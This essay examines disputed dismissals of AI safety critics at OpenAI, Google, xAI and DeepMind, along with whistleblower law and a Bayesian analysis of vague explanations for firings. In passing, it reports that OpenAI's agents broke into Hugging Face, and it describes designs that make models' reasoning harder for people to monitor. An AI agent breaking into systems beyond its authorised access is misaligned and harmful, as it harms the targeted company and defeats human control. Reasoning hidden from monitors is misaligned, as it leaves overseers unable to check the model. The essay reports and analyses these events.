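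A critic can also be guilty of leaking. If the researcher did describe the design, perhaps because she thought the evaluator needed to know, colleagues who remember her objections may still assume the company is retaliating. The company can't easily correct them without publishing more of what it wanted to protect. Investigators shouldn't drop critics from the list of suspects, since someone who believes the public is in danger has more reason to disclose secrets. But they should require the same evidence against critics as against anyone else.

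### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI systems more intelligent than themselves. In April 2024 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI had dismissed him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. The dismissals followed an internal investigation, but it was not clear what the two had allegedly leaked, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*.

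The dismissals came five months after the board briefly removed Sam Altman, and The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* reported that they followed an internal power struggle. Aschenbrenner was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had taken part in the attempt to remove Altman. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, Aschenbrenner also appears not to have signed the letter in which 95% of staff demanded Altman's return.

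Aschenbrenner gave his version in June 2024, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #8*, welcomed the details but cautioned that this was the story "at least according to Leopold". By his account, Aschenbrenner had written an internal memo arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to keep its most important secrets from foreign governments. After a serious security incident, he sent the memo to some board members. This displeased the company's leaders, and HR gave him a formal warning. He said HR also called his worry about Chinese espionage racist.

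The alleged leak was a separate document from the security memo. Aschenbrenner said it contained ideas about the safety and security measures OpenAI would need on the way to artificial general intelligence, and that he had shared it with three outside researchers for feedback after removing a reference to a future computing cluster. He said sharing safety ideas like this was normal at the company. When he asked which part was confidential, OpenAI pointed to a passage about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028, which he thought the company had already discussed in public. He also claimed that someone told him the security memo was the reason he was being dismissed rather than warned.

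OpenAI reportedly gave leaking as its reason for firing Leopold Aschenbrenner. It told the New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure, and that it disagreed with many of his later claims, including his description of its security.

Both sides agree that he gave something to outsiders, but they disagree about whether it was confidential and whether it was why he was fired. OpenAI could reasonably treat a planning date as confidential even if executives had mentioned similar dates, because outsiders could learn from an internal document that the company was acting on them. Still, if the document was as harmless as he said, firing him was a severe penalty for something a reminder would have corrected. Nobody outside OpenAI can check this without the document. The remark about the memo would be the most damaging evidence against OpenAI, but he is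 the only source for it.

### The Astra article and the inquiry of September 2026

The dismissals of October 2026 also involved documents for outside researchers, this time about how far people can read an AI model's reasoning. Many current models work through a problem in a written "chain of thought" before they answer. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni led a 2025 paper arguing that developers should preserve this chance to see how a model reaches its decisions. Jasmine Wang was a co-author. All three later worked on safety at OpenAI, Wang as a program manager.

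The Wall Street Journal's fullest account of what followed, available in Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, begins in the summer, when staff at several labs were discussing designs that would let a model reason for longer while writing down less of its reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI chat channel with about two dozen members, including Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist. By August, Balesni and others had written a similar proposal, which he said he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He also sent Greenblatt a copy. He said that OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it, and that he had first removed company secrets.

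Korbak's contact with Greenblatt began differently, because his job required it. OpenAI had asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate how OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July. Korbak was METR's main technical contact at OpenAI, and METR hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help read the logs. Korbak said that they communicated through OpenAI's chat system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI's investigators later suspected Greenblatt of leaking.

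On 1 September, The Information claimed that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the reporting "confused", though he too was worried about a race towards models that nobody can monitor. Within weeks an OpenAI official announced an inquiry into the leak. The security team interviewed Balesni, Korbak, Wang and others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators said they suspected Greenblatt of the leak and wanted to read his Signal messages with the researchers. The investigators found that some of the three had turned on disappearing messages.

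About a week later, on 1 October, OpenAI called the three into separate meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that a security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building.

OpenAI did not name the three that day. It said that they had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures", and that their misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside group, as thezvi recorded.

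### The letter and the reply

On 8 October the three published a four-page letter to members of OpenAI's board and to its safety committees. They denied being the source for The Information and said they had kept within their duties when dealing with outsiders. They asked OpenAI to keep its public promise to place outside safety auditors inside the company, to preserve the ability to monitor its models, and to support open discussion between its researchers and other safety experts. They feared the company would use their dismissals as a "pretext for stepping away from those partnerships", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

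OpenAI told staff on 7 October that it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations, and replied in public two days later. Its research leaders wrote that the inquiry had found a serious breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter", according to Financial Express. They said they generally keep individual employment matters private and that a public argument would resolve nothing. They were also finalising contracts with outside assessors.

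OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct with multiple violations, but it gave no specifics and did not connect the dismissals with METR (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). The Journal's later account included a few more answers.

| Allegation | The researchers' answer | OpenAI's answer | Still undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
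| The three leaked details of model designs to an outside researcher | All three say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside. Greenblatt denies giving any to The Information | They broke clear policies on handling sensitive information | What the information was, who received it, and whether the inquiry found the article's source |
| Korbak and Balesni used disappearing messages on Signal | Korbak calls them a basic security practice, and says talking to METR was his job | Signal was not approved, but its use was not the only reason | The wording of the rule, and whether others who used Signal faced any penalty |
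| Balesni spoke too much to outside safety groups | He had permission, removed sensitive details and kept his managers informed | Many staff work with such groups, and nobody lost a job for raising concerns | What he had permission to discuss, and how he is supposed to have exceeded it |
| Wang repeatedly accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting. She asked it to remove the access, opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it at once | The access itself was not a problem | What OpenAI did object to |
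| There was a wider pattern of misconduct | None of the three received a written explanation of what they had mishandled | The company keeps employment matters private | Almost everything, including whether the same pattern applies to all three |

OpenAI has not publicly accused any of the three of being The Information's source. The inquiry began as a search for a leaker and ended with dismissals for mishandling information, a broader charge. Investigators who read enough people's messages will find broken rules whether or not they find the leaker, so a violation isn't by itself evidence that the employee was the source.

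The company says its policies were clear, while the researchers say they worked within the norms of the time. Both can be true, because a written rule may forbid unapproved apps that many employees use, and someone who follows her colleagues breaks it in good faith. According to the letter, OpenAI was also making up some of its internal policies as it went along during the Hugging Face investigation. If the case rests mostly on the use of Signal, the important question is whether OpenAI would have dismissed anyone else for the same chats. Common practice in the office matters much less if the undisclosed evidence shows that one of the researchers passed on a design.

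Wang's case is the hardest to make sense of. She says OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email as the reason, yet the company told the Journal that it had no problem with the access itself. It may have objected to something she did with what she read, or the reason it gave her may not have been the real one. She also says that her phone's mail app mixed the executive's messages with her own, and that she had asked the IT department nearly a year earlier to remove her access. That request should have left a record, so OpenAI could confirm or dispute it without revealing what was in the email.

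OpenAI can fairly say that it had tolerated a good deal of open criticism from these people. Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what the company did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so. Wang had joined 1,385 others, by her guess 8–10% of all frontier lab employees, in signing a petition asking the American government to slow AI development. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak nevertheless believes that he lost his job for warning that people were losing the ability to monitor AI agents, and Balesni thinks that the three put safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. Balesni has since sounded less certain, posting on X after the Journal's account that part of him hoped it was only a badly run investigation "mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep".

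OpenAI's explanation may be vague partly because of Aschenbrenner's case. thezvi noted that Aschenbrenner says he was told exactly what he was fired for, and that the detail made OpenAI look worse. A company's lawyers could conclude that explaining less is safer, even when the evidence is good. Privacy and the risk of a defamation claim are also reasons to say less. But employees who can't see the evidence have to judge by the company's record, and thezvi reported that most outsiders who discussed the dismissals believed the researchers.

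None of the three appears to have sued OpenAI so far, and the board does not appear to have replied publicly. The fear that the company would drop METR has not come true. Later in October, OpenAI announced that it had run a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood worked inside the company, though METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share.

### Espionage and the Pentagon bill

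Two days before the dismissals, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, introduced a bill on insider threats at AI companies, meaning people who could use their authorised access to steal or sabotage what a company wants to protect. The next day, OpenAI found a recording device plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco.

Federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer and Saudi national, on 9 October and charged him with planting a covert recording device at the company's San Francisco office. Prosecutors say he hid the device in toilet paper and installed it on about 28 September, according to CNA's *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested by FBI for planting covert recording device*. ABP Live's *Saudi National Arrested For Planting Recording Device At OpenAI San Francisco Office* reports that they also cite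 security footage, his searches for meeting rooms and executives' schedules, and a second device that the security team found in an unattended bag. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. OpenAI says it has found no sign that he took source code or model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model.

The recorder can't have prompted the inquiry into the three researchers, because OpenAI examined their phones about a week before 1 October, several days before prosecutors think the recorder was in place. OpenAI found the recorder the day before it dismissed the researchers, which could have made managers less willing to give anyone the benefit of the doubt, but no public evidence connects the cases.

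The two cases differ in how much outsiders can check. Prosecutors have described footage, searches and devices, and a judge will hear the defence. In the researchers' case, the public has only the company's conclusion. Most workplace misconduct is not a crime and never comes before a judge, so the lack of public evidence doesn't make that conclusion wrong.

The security argument holds even if everyone involved is honest. A researcher at a nonprofit who talks to several labs may carry an idea from one to another without meaning to, and a foreign intelligence service may find the researcher's phone easier to break into than OpenAI's servers. A rule that keeps work conversations on approved systems protects the company against both risks. Enforcing such a rule is reasonable, though dismissing people for a first breach is harder to defend.

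US lawmakers are pressing AI companies to tighten security. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC For AI* (2026) explains that Congress has already told the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI systems it buys, and that contractors will have to comply with it. Jackson's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (June 2026) proposed guidance for the Pentagon's AI contractors on vetting staff, monitoring access and detecting unusual behaviour, but its text made the guidance voluntary.

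The senators' bill, S. 5601, would set compulsory rules for the largest suppliers. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026), it covers companies that have or want Defense Department AI contracts worth at least $100 million in total. They must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years, or use a model from a company that did. Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the Pentagon would have to issue rules requiring these suppliers to report how they vet staff, control access and guard against insiders. Suppliers would also have to report known or suspected incidents such as espionage, unauthorised access or theft, and renew the report at least every 90 days. Reports of anything that posed an acute risk to national security would have to reach the Pentagon within 72 hours, and the armed services committees of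 Congress within seven days after that.

The bill is still with the Senate Armed Services Committee. Banks argued for it on television and mentioned Chinese nationals working in American labs, according to Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*. On 7 October he wrote to the defence secretary, citing the conviction of a former Google engineer. IANS's *US senator warns of China threat in military AI models* noted, however, that his letter identified no new case of espionage at the companies working with the military. Aschenbrenner says OpenAI reprimanded him for a similar warning before it dismissed him.

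A law like S. 5601 could protect the labs from people like Ding but also make life harder for honest researchers. If a company must report suspected incidents and might lose a Pentagon contract for missing one, it has a reason to open more inquiries on weaker evidence. In the earlier example with 100 suspects, the company would search more phones and find more innocent people with disappearing messages. Researchers from abroad would have the most to fear, because they may be suspected first and because losing a job can mean losing the right to stay in the country.

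Congress could reduce this risk simply by stating that approved contact with a safety evaluator is not in itself a reportable incident. The duty to report policies might even help, since companies would have to write their rules down first.

In January 2026 the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, published advice on assembling an insider-threat team from several disciplines, according to Inside Privacy's *Insider Threats*. At a frontier lab, the team investigating a leak should include someone from safety research. A security officer may see a long encrypted chat with a nonprofit as an obvious warning sign, while someone who has worked with auditors would know how common such chats are and what to ask about this one.

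### What staff can safely tell an auditor

Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues say they are now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. Wang worries that employees won't tell auditors what is really going on. Both are second-hand reports from people in dispute with the company, and nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff. Colleagues may also have kept quiet in public because they know they haven't seen the evidence. But fear would be a reasonable reaction to what employees do know, which is that three people whose work involved outside safety experts lost their jobs on the same day and the company has not explained which of their actions it considered unacceptable.

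Staff's fear of being punished for talking to outsiders matters more for auditors than for most other outsiders, because auditors depend on staff to tell them where to look. Auditors can learn from logs what a model did, but an engineer can tell them that the team switched off a check last month or that the test environment differs from the real one. If she thinks a helpful answer has a 5% chance of ending her career, she will probably answer only what the auditor asks, and the company could pass its audit with the problem still there.

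Clear rules would remove much of this fear. They would need to state which outsiders employees may talk to, about what and through which apps, and who can approve exceptions in writing. Anthropic has partly done this in its agreement with METR, which gives METR's evaluators access similar to that of employees. Anthropic staff should share information with METR except in listed categories, such as model architectures (the models' internal designs).

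An Anthropic employee can therefore know in advance that she mustn't discuss a new architecture with METR. That makes her less likely to breach confidentiality by accident, but the auditors may learn less about the kind of change that worried Korbak and Balesni. A better rule would name a few evaluators who may hear about architectures under strict conditions. The company would still risk a leak, but much less than if each researcher decided for herself whom to trust.

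In their letter, the three asked OpenAI to explain how employees may work with outside safety organisations. The company could do this without revealing anything about their cases. It has promised to remain "extremely forgiving" of mistakes made in good faith, but employees can't tell which mistakes this covers until they know what the company refused to forgive in October.

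## Dismissals whose reasons are disputed

According to Huo's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 say the company punished them for being outspoken about safety, which OpenAI disputes. AI companies and their critics have had similar disputes since at least 2020. An employee objects to something, the company dismisses her and gives another reason, and the evidence that could settle the matter stays private.

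### Why motive is hard to establish

A company can dismiss a critic for reasons other than her criticism. Critics can miss deadlines or mistreat colleagues like anyone else, and it would be unfair to their coworkers if criticising the company made them impossible to dismiss. But few people follow every rule for a year, so a manager who wants to get rid of a critic can usually find another reason to dismiss her.

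In law, a pretext is a stated reason that conceals the real one, and the stated reason can still be true. Suppose a lab dismisses an engineer for keeping work files on her own laptop, and she did keep them there. If half her team does the same and nobody objected until she criticised a release, the breach doesn't explain the dismissal, and someone who checks only whether she broke the rule will reach the wrong conclusion.

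Even the people involved may not know the real reason for a dismissal. A manager who finds a critic exhausting may judge her work more harshly without noticing, and later say sincerely that he dismissed her for poor work. The critic knows what she objected to, but she didn't hear what managers said when they discussed her.

The reason for a dismissal is even harder to establish in a reorganisation, because a company can abolish a critic's job along with several others. HRreview's *Google employee claims redundancy followed harassment report* describes a British case in which Google said the changes to the employee's role and department were business decisions. The tribunal had not ruled when HRreview reported on the claim.

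### Who has to prove what

An employee who sues for retaliation normally has to show that they made a legally protected complaint or disclosure, that they suffered a harm such as dismissal or demotion, and that the complaint or disclosure caused the harm. Many complaints about AI safety are not legally protected. Causation is usually the hardest part to show, because the employer holds most of the evidence about it.

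American courts often use a method from *McDonnell Douglas v. Green*, a 1973 discrimination case. The employee first presents facts that suggest retaliation, such as a short gap between her complaint and her dismissal. The employer then states a legitimate reason, which the employee must prove is a pretext. She can point to colleagues who did the same thing and kept their jobs, reasons that changed over time, or procedures that managers skipped.

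The "contributing factor" test is easier for employees to meet. It applies under several federal whistleblower laws, including the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which covers fraud at listed companies. The employee has to show that her protected act more likely than not played some part in the decision. If she does, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have made the same decision anyway. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that the employee does not have to prove that the employer intended to retaliate.

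California uses the same test for its main whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code. The state's supreme court confirmed in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022) that employees suing under it don't have to prove that the employer's stated reason was a pretext. Since 2024, California courts have also presumed retaliation if the employer acted against the employee within 90 days of the protected act, although the employer can rebut that presumption.

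Suppose the engineer reports a suspected breach of the law, and the lab dismisses her a month later for missing deadlines. An email shows that her manager mentioned the report when he recommended dismissing her. Under the contributing-factor test, that may be enough to shift the burden to the lab. The lab would then need strong evidence that it dismisses people for missing deadlines like hers, such as records of others it dismissed for the same reason. If the evidence on this point is evenly balanced, she wins. Under the older method she would probably lose, because she would not have proved that the deadlines were a pretext.

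British law applies different tests to different harms. An employee who says she lost her job for whistleblowing has to show that it was the main reason, but for lesser harms, called detriments, it is enough that her disclosure materially influenced the employer. Simmons & Simmons' *Employment Law Alert UK* (2025) describes how the detriment test applied to Chris Day, a doctor who sued an NHS trust. A tribunal accepted that one statement was a detriment to him but found that his disclosures had not materially influenced it, and he lost his appeal. The appeal tribunal also confirmed that protection from detriment can continue after the job ends.

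A verdict may not match the company's real reason for dismissing someone. A company that had a good reason can lose because it kept poor records, and one that punished an employee for complaining can win if the law didn't protect her complaint. Many claims end in a private settlement or arbitration, so the public learns very little about them.

### Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell at Google

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's AI ethics team. In 2020 they worked with several others on a paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, about the risks of large language models, including their energy use and the biases they pick up from text. That November, Google managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. She asked who had reviewed it and what they had objected to, and wrote that if Google would not meet her conditions, she would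 arrange a date to leave. She also emailed an internal group for women and their allies to complain about her treatment and Google's record on diversity.

On 2 December, a manager wrote to Gebru that Google accepted her resignation with immediate effect, and that parts of her group email did not meet its expectations of a manager. Gebru says she never resigned and Google fired her. Google can cite her ultimatum as evidence that she resigned, but she had proposed to leave later than the date Google chose, if at all.

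Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, said that the paper ignored relevant work and that Gebru's team had submitted it for review only a day before the deadline, instead of two weeks. Her colleagues replied that, by their own count, almost half of the papers sent for review had come with a day's notice or less. A comparison like this can show that a stated reason is a pretext, but it doesn't answer Dean's complaint about the paper's quality.

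Gebru's case is unusual because Google cited criticism, in her group email, as a reason for ending her employment at once. A court might therefore have found it easy to link the criticism to that decision. It would have been harder to decide whether the law protected anything she had done, because legal protection often covers complaints about discrimination but seldom covers a paper about the energy use of language models.

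Mitchell openly criticised Google's treatment of Gebru and, according to press reports, used a script to search her own email for evidence of it. Google locked her account in January 2021 and dismissed her on 19 February. It said she had broken its code of conduct and security rules and had taken confidential business documents and other employees' private data out of its systems.

Any employer would take the copying Google described seriously, and collecting evidence of discrimination does not entitle an employee to copy whatever she likes. But an employee who expects a dispute has a clear reason to save evidence while she still has access to it. If Mitchell did what Google described, the useful question is whether Google would have dismissed another manager for copying the same files for some other purpose. Google has not published enough for outsiders to tell.

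No court has ruled on either departure, and neither woman appears to have sued. Google reviewed how Gebru had left but did not publish the findings. It announced new procedures for sensitive departures on the day it dismissed Mitchell.

### Ryan Beiermeister at OpenAI

Ryan Beiermeister was the OpenAI vice president whose team wrote the rules for how people may use its products. In October 2025, Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would get an "adult mode" for sexual content. Beiermeister told colleagues she opposed it. According to Landymore, in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"*, which relied on Wall Street Journal reporting, she also thought that the company's safeguards against child exploitation material were too weak and that it was not doing enough to keep adult content from teenagers.

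OpenAI dismissed her in early January 2026, after a leave of absence, and the Journal reported the dismissal on 10 February. The company said it dismissed her because she had discriminated against a male employee, according to CNN's *AI researchers are sounding the alarm on their way out the door* (2026). She told the Journal that the allegation was "absolutely false". OpenAI said that she had made valuable contributions and that her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised.

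Objecting to risky features was an important part of Beiermeister's job. Thubron, in *OpenAI executive who opposed ChatGPT "adult mode" fired over sex discrimination claim*, mentions that the company's advisory council on well-being and AI had also asked it to reconsider the feature. If other senior staff opposed it as strongly and kept their jobs, retaliation would look less likely, but nobody has published such a comparison. The timing is weak evidence of retaliation. She lost her job shortly before the planned launch, when removing an opponent would have been convenient, but OpenAI was preparing the launch all winter, and a dismissal at any point in those months would have looked the same.

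Landymore hints that the accusation was connected to a mentoring programme for women that Beiermeister started in early 2025. That is speculation, since no public account describes what her colleague complained about. OpenAI had to take a discrimination complaint seriously whatever Beiermeister thought of adult mode, and dropping it because she was a critic could have wronged the man who made it. His privacy is also a decent reason to withhold the details, but OpenAI could have said whether someone independent of her managers had investigated.

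Beiermeister does not appear to have sued. Her opposition to adult mode would be a weak basis for a whistleblower claim, because offering sexual content to adults is generally legal. Her worry about child exploitation material would be a stronger basis if she reasonably suspected the company was breaking the law.

### Devin Kim's suit against xAI

Of these critics, only Devin Kim has put a detailed account before an American court. His lawyers, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, filed the complaint, *Devin Kim v. X.AI Corp. and Space Exploration Technologies Corp* (2026), in Santa Clara County, California, on 9 June 2026. The second defendant, SpaceX, owns xAI. The complaint contains one side's allegations, which no court has yet tested.

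Kim joined xAI as an engineer in April 2024, when it had about thirty employees. In December it promoted him to lead its research tools, reporting to Jimmy Ba, a co-founder. Kim says that he began complaining that month about how little xAI spent on safety. During 2025 he warned that its chatbot, Grok, could help people make bombs or biological weapons, and proposed testing it more rigorously and training it to refuse dangerous questions. He also studied bias in Grok with Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser. In August he reported to the legal department that the model discriminated against certain racial groups. He alleges that Ba called AI safety "useless" and said that AI would kill everyone anyway.

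On Friday 12 September 2025, Kim briefed Elon Musk on the project. Musk told him that he had asked Ba to name a single rubric xAI used to evaluate its models, and that Ba could not. On Monday evening, Ba took Kim to an interview room, told him that the safety project was "not working out" and dismissed him. Kim had been planning a demonstration for the company's leaders around that week. Kim phoned Hendrycks during the meeting, and Hendrycks objected that there was no basis for the dismissal. Hendrycks called him that night and said that he had argued with Ba again, and that Ba kept changing his reason. Kim wrote to Musk asking for his job back and got no answer.

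If a court accepts this account, the timing and the changing reasons would be good evidence of retaliation. xAI dismissed Kim one working day after he briefed Musk and within about six weeks of his report to the lawyers, well inside California's 90-day window. But Kim knows about the changing reasons only through Hendrycks, whose testimony could be decisive. Hendrycks is not a disinterested witness. The Spokesman-Review's *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns* reports that he founded the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that named Kim its president the week before Kim sued.

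xAI could also use Kim's own timeline against him. He says that he complained for nine months, during which the company let him move to the safety team full-time, so it evidently put up with a good deal of criticism. His lawyers could answer that a written report to the legal department and a briefing to Musk were more threatening to Ba than complaints to Ba himself. A further possibility is that Ba was embarrassed by Musk's question and took it out on a subordinate. Whether that would count as retaliation depends on how far the embarrassment came from Kim's disclosures. The complaint also alleges that xAI wanted to stop his equity from vesting, which would be a different wrong.

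Kim complained inside the company, which California's section 1102.5 protects if the employee had reasonable cause to believe he was reporting a breach of the law. The law firm Blumenthal Nordrehaug Bhowmik DeBlouw, in *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*, says the section also covers threats to public health or safety, but its wording is narrower than that. Kim's lawyers have therefore tied his warnings to particular laws, such as a federal ban on teaching someone to make a weapon of mass destruction while knowing that they intend to use it for violence. xAI will probably reply that nobody there knew of any such user, but Kim only has to prove that his belief was reasonable, not that xAI broke the law.

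His lawyers also argue that later events proved him right. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) noted that the suit came months after a global uproar over people using Grok to undress others in pictures. The uproar supports his judgement about the model, but it can't show what Ba was thinking the previous September.

Kim sued three days before SpaceX's planned stock market listing. The timing gave him leverage whether or not his claims were true. xAI and SpaceX did not immediately comment. Ba had left xAI in February 2026 to return to the University of Toronto, according to Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?*, but a company normally remains accountable for a dismissal after the manager responsible leaves. No ruling has been publicly reported yet.

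### The DeepMind engineer's claim in Britain

An engineer of Palestinian heritage who worked at Google DeepMind in London has brought an employment tribunal claim against Google. He has not made his name public. He objected to Google's supply of cloud and AI services to the Israeli military and to its decision in February 2025 to drop a pledge not to build AI for weapons and surveillance. According to IBTimes UK's *Google Accused of Retaliation After Reportedly Sacking Employee*, in his flyers he stated that Google was providing military AI to "forces committing genocide" and asked colleagues, "Is your paycheck worth this?" He also emailed colleagues and urged them to consider forming a union.

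Foxglove, a campaign group that supports the engineer's case, reports in *Google facing court for retaliation against Gaza whistleblower* (2026) that Google's human resources staff met him and left him with the strong impression that they wanted him to stop. He then distributed more flyers and posters. Foxglove says Google dismissed him in October 2025, whereas Computer Weekly's *Google AI engineer claims dismissal for opposing tech sales to Israel* gives September. Google says he resigned, according to IBTimes UK.

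Google says the engineer resigned, as it said of Gebru. If the tribunal agrees, he can win his dismissal claim only by showing that the company's conduct forced him out. Google told Computer Weekly that his account "does not accurately reflect the facts" and that it would not dismiss anyone for sharing opinions or debating constructively in line with its policies. Because of the reference to its policies, Google could accept that he was entitled to his opinion and still object to the flyers.

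He claims unfair dismissal, whistleblowing detriment and discrimination against his belief that no one should be complicit in war crimes. For the whistleblowing claim, he must have disclosed information that he reasonably believed was in the public interest and showed a failure such as a crime or a breach of a legal obligation, as IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* explains. He relies on the duty to prevent genocide, but international law places that duty on states, so he may struggle to show that it applied to Google. His question about colleagues' pay may also not count as disclosing information. The belief claim may be stronger, but British courts let employers take proportionate action against employees who express a protected belief in an objectionable way.

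Sofia Liguori, another DeepMind engineer in London, made similar criticisms, but Google did not dismiss her. She told Breese that she wrote to her team in August 2025 to ask how they could do AI for good and not mention Project Nimbus, Google and Amazon's cloud contract with Israel. In Breese's *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (2026), Liguori says that a senior manager refused to put the subject on a meeting's agenda, and that her posts disappeared from internal channels if they contained the word "genocide". She resigned in October 2026.

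This suggests that accusing Google of complicity in genocide was not enough to get someone fired there. But Liguori wrote mainly to colleagues through internal channels, whereas the engineer distributed flyers across the London offices and promoted a union. Google may have objected to the engineer's methods because they were disruptive or because they were effective. A tribunal with access to the managers' emails could find out which, but it does not appear to have ruled.

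### How much a vague explanation proves

People who hear that a company has dismissed a critic and won't say exactly why often take the vagueness as a sign of guilt. Bayes' rule shows how far that is justified. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of dismissals of critics are retaliatory. Companies give a vague explanation in 80% of retaliatory dismissals and 50% of legitimate ones. After a vague explanation, the probability of retaliation is

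(0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.5) ≈ 41%

The vague explanation raises the estimated probability that the dismissal was illegitimate from 30% to 41%, so it is still more likely to have been legitimate. The increase is small because even companies with nothing to hide have reasons to say little. If companies were equally vague about legitimate and illegitimate dismissals, a vague explanation would leave the estimate at 30%.

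Better evidence would move it much further. The table continues the example, again with invented numbers.

| What outsiders learn | Chance if retaliatory | Chance if legitimate | Estimate before | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company gives a vague explanation | 80% | 50% | 30% | 41% |
| It gives a specific written reason instead | 20% | 50% | 30% | 15% |
| After a vague explanation, an independent reviewer backs the company | 20% | 90% | 41% | 13% |
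| After a vague explanation, an independent reviewer rejects its account | 80% | 10% | 41% | 85% |
| After a vague explanation, a reviewer under the company's control backs it | 80% | 95% | 41% | 37% |

A specific written reason for a dismissal helps because people can check it. If a company writes that an engineer copied certain files on a certain day, she can produce her manager's permission, and the company can't easily give a different reason in court. But if companies learn that outsiders trust written reasons, those that retaliate will write more convincing ones, and a written reason will then lower the estimated chance of retaliation by less.

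In Britain, an employee with two years' service can demand a written statement of the reasons for her dismissal, and the employer has 14 days to provide it. At-will employees in the United States often have no such right. A lab that wanted to protect a dismissed employee's privacy could still give her the reasons and let her decide whether to publish them. That would not settle cases that involve a third person, such as Beiermeister's, where an independent reviewer would be more useful.

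A reviewer's conclusion is stronger evidence when the reviewer could plausibly have reached the opposite one. A reviewer who is chosen by the managers who made the decision, sees only the files they select and cannot publish will usually clear them, whether or not they acted properly. The last row of the table therefore changes the estimate very little. Google's unpublished review of Gebru's departure may have been thorough, but outsiders could not learn much from it.

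### How common retaliation is

The starting figure of 30% was invented, and real surveys can't provide a reliable replacement. In surveys by the Ethics and Compliance Initiative, an American research organisation, about a fifth of US employees who had reported misconduct at work said in 2013 that they had suffered retaliation. The figure was 44% in 2017 and 79% in 2020. Retaliation is unlikely to have almost quadrupled in seven years, so some of the rise probably reflects changes in the questions, the sample or what people call retaliation.

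These surveys rely on employees' own judgement of why they were treated badly. Someone who reports misconduct and then gets a poor appraisal may see it as retaliation even if the appraisal was fair. The surveys also count milder harms, such as being excluded by colleagues, along with lost promotions and jobs. But they mostly cover people who are in work, so they can miss those who lost a job and haven't found another.

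*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) covers cases closer to those of the AI critics. Among named employees who had helped to expose fraud at large American companies, 82% alleged that the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties. This figure also rests on the employees' own allegations, and it is probably much too high for an engineer who complains to her manager, because these employees had exposed serious wrongdoing in public.

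*Whistleblowing in Organizations* (Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, 2005) is a meta-analysis of 26 samples totalling 18,781 people. It examined what correlates with whistleblowing and retaliation, so it doesn't provide a single rate. It concluded that a whistleblower's situation, such as how much support she has, may predict retaliation better than her personal characteristics. This applies to the cases above loosely at best, but it gives some reason to doubt companies that attribute a conflict entirely to the critic's personality.

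Even a perfect survey of this kind would show only how many critics suffer retaliation. The Bayesian example starts from a different figure, the share of dismissed critics whose dismissal was retaliatory. Suppose 1,000 employees complain, and within a year their companies dismiss 50 of them for ordinary reasons and 20 in retaliation. Only 2% of the critics were dismissed in retaliation, but they make up about 29% of the 70 who were dismissed. So a company can be right that it hardly ever dismisses people for speaking out, and a critic it dismissed can still have good reason to suspect retaliation.

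### What colleagues conclude

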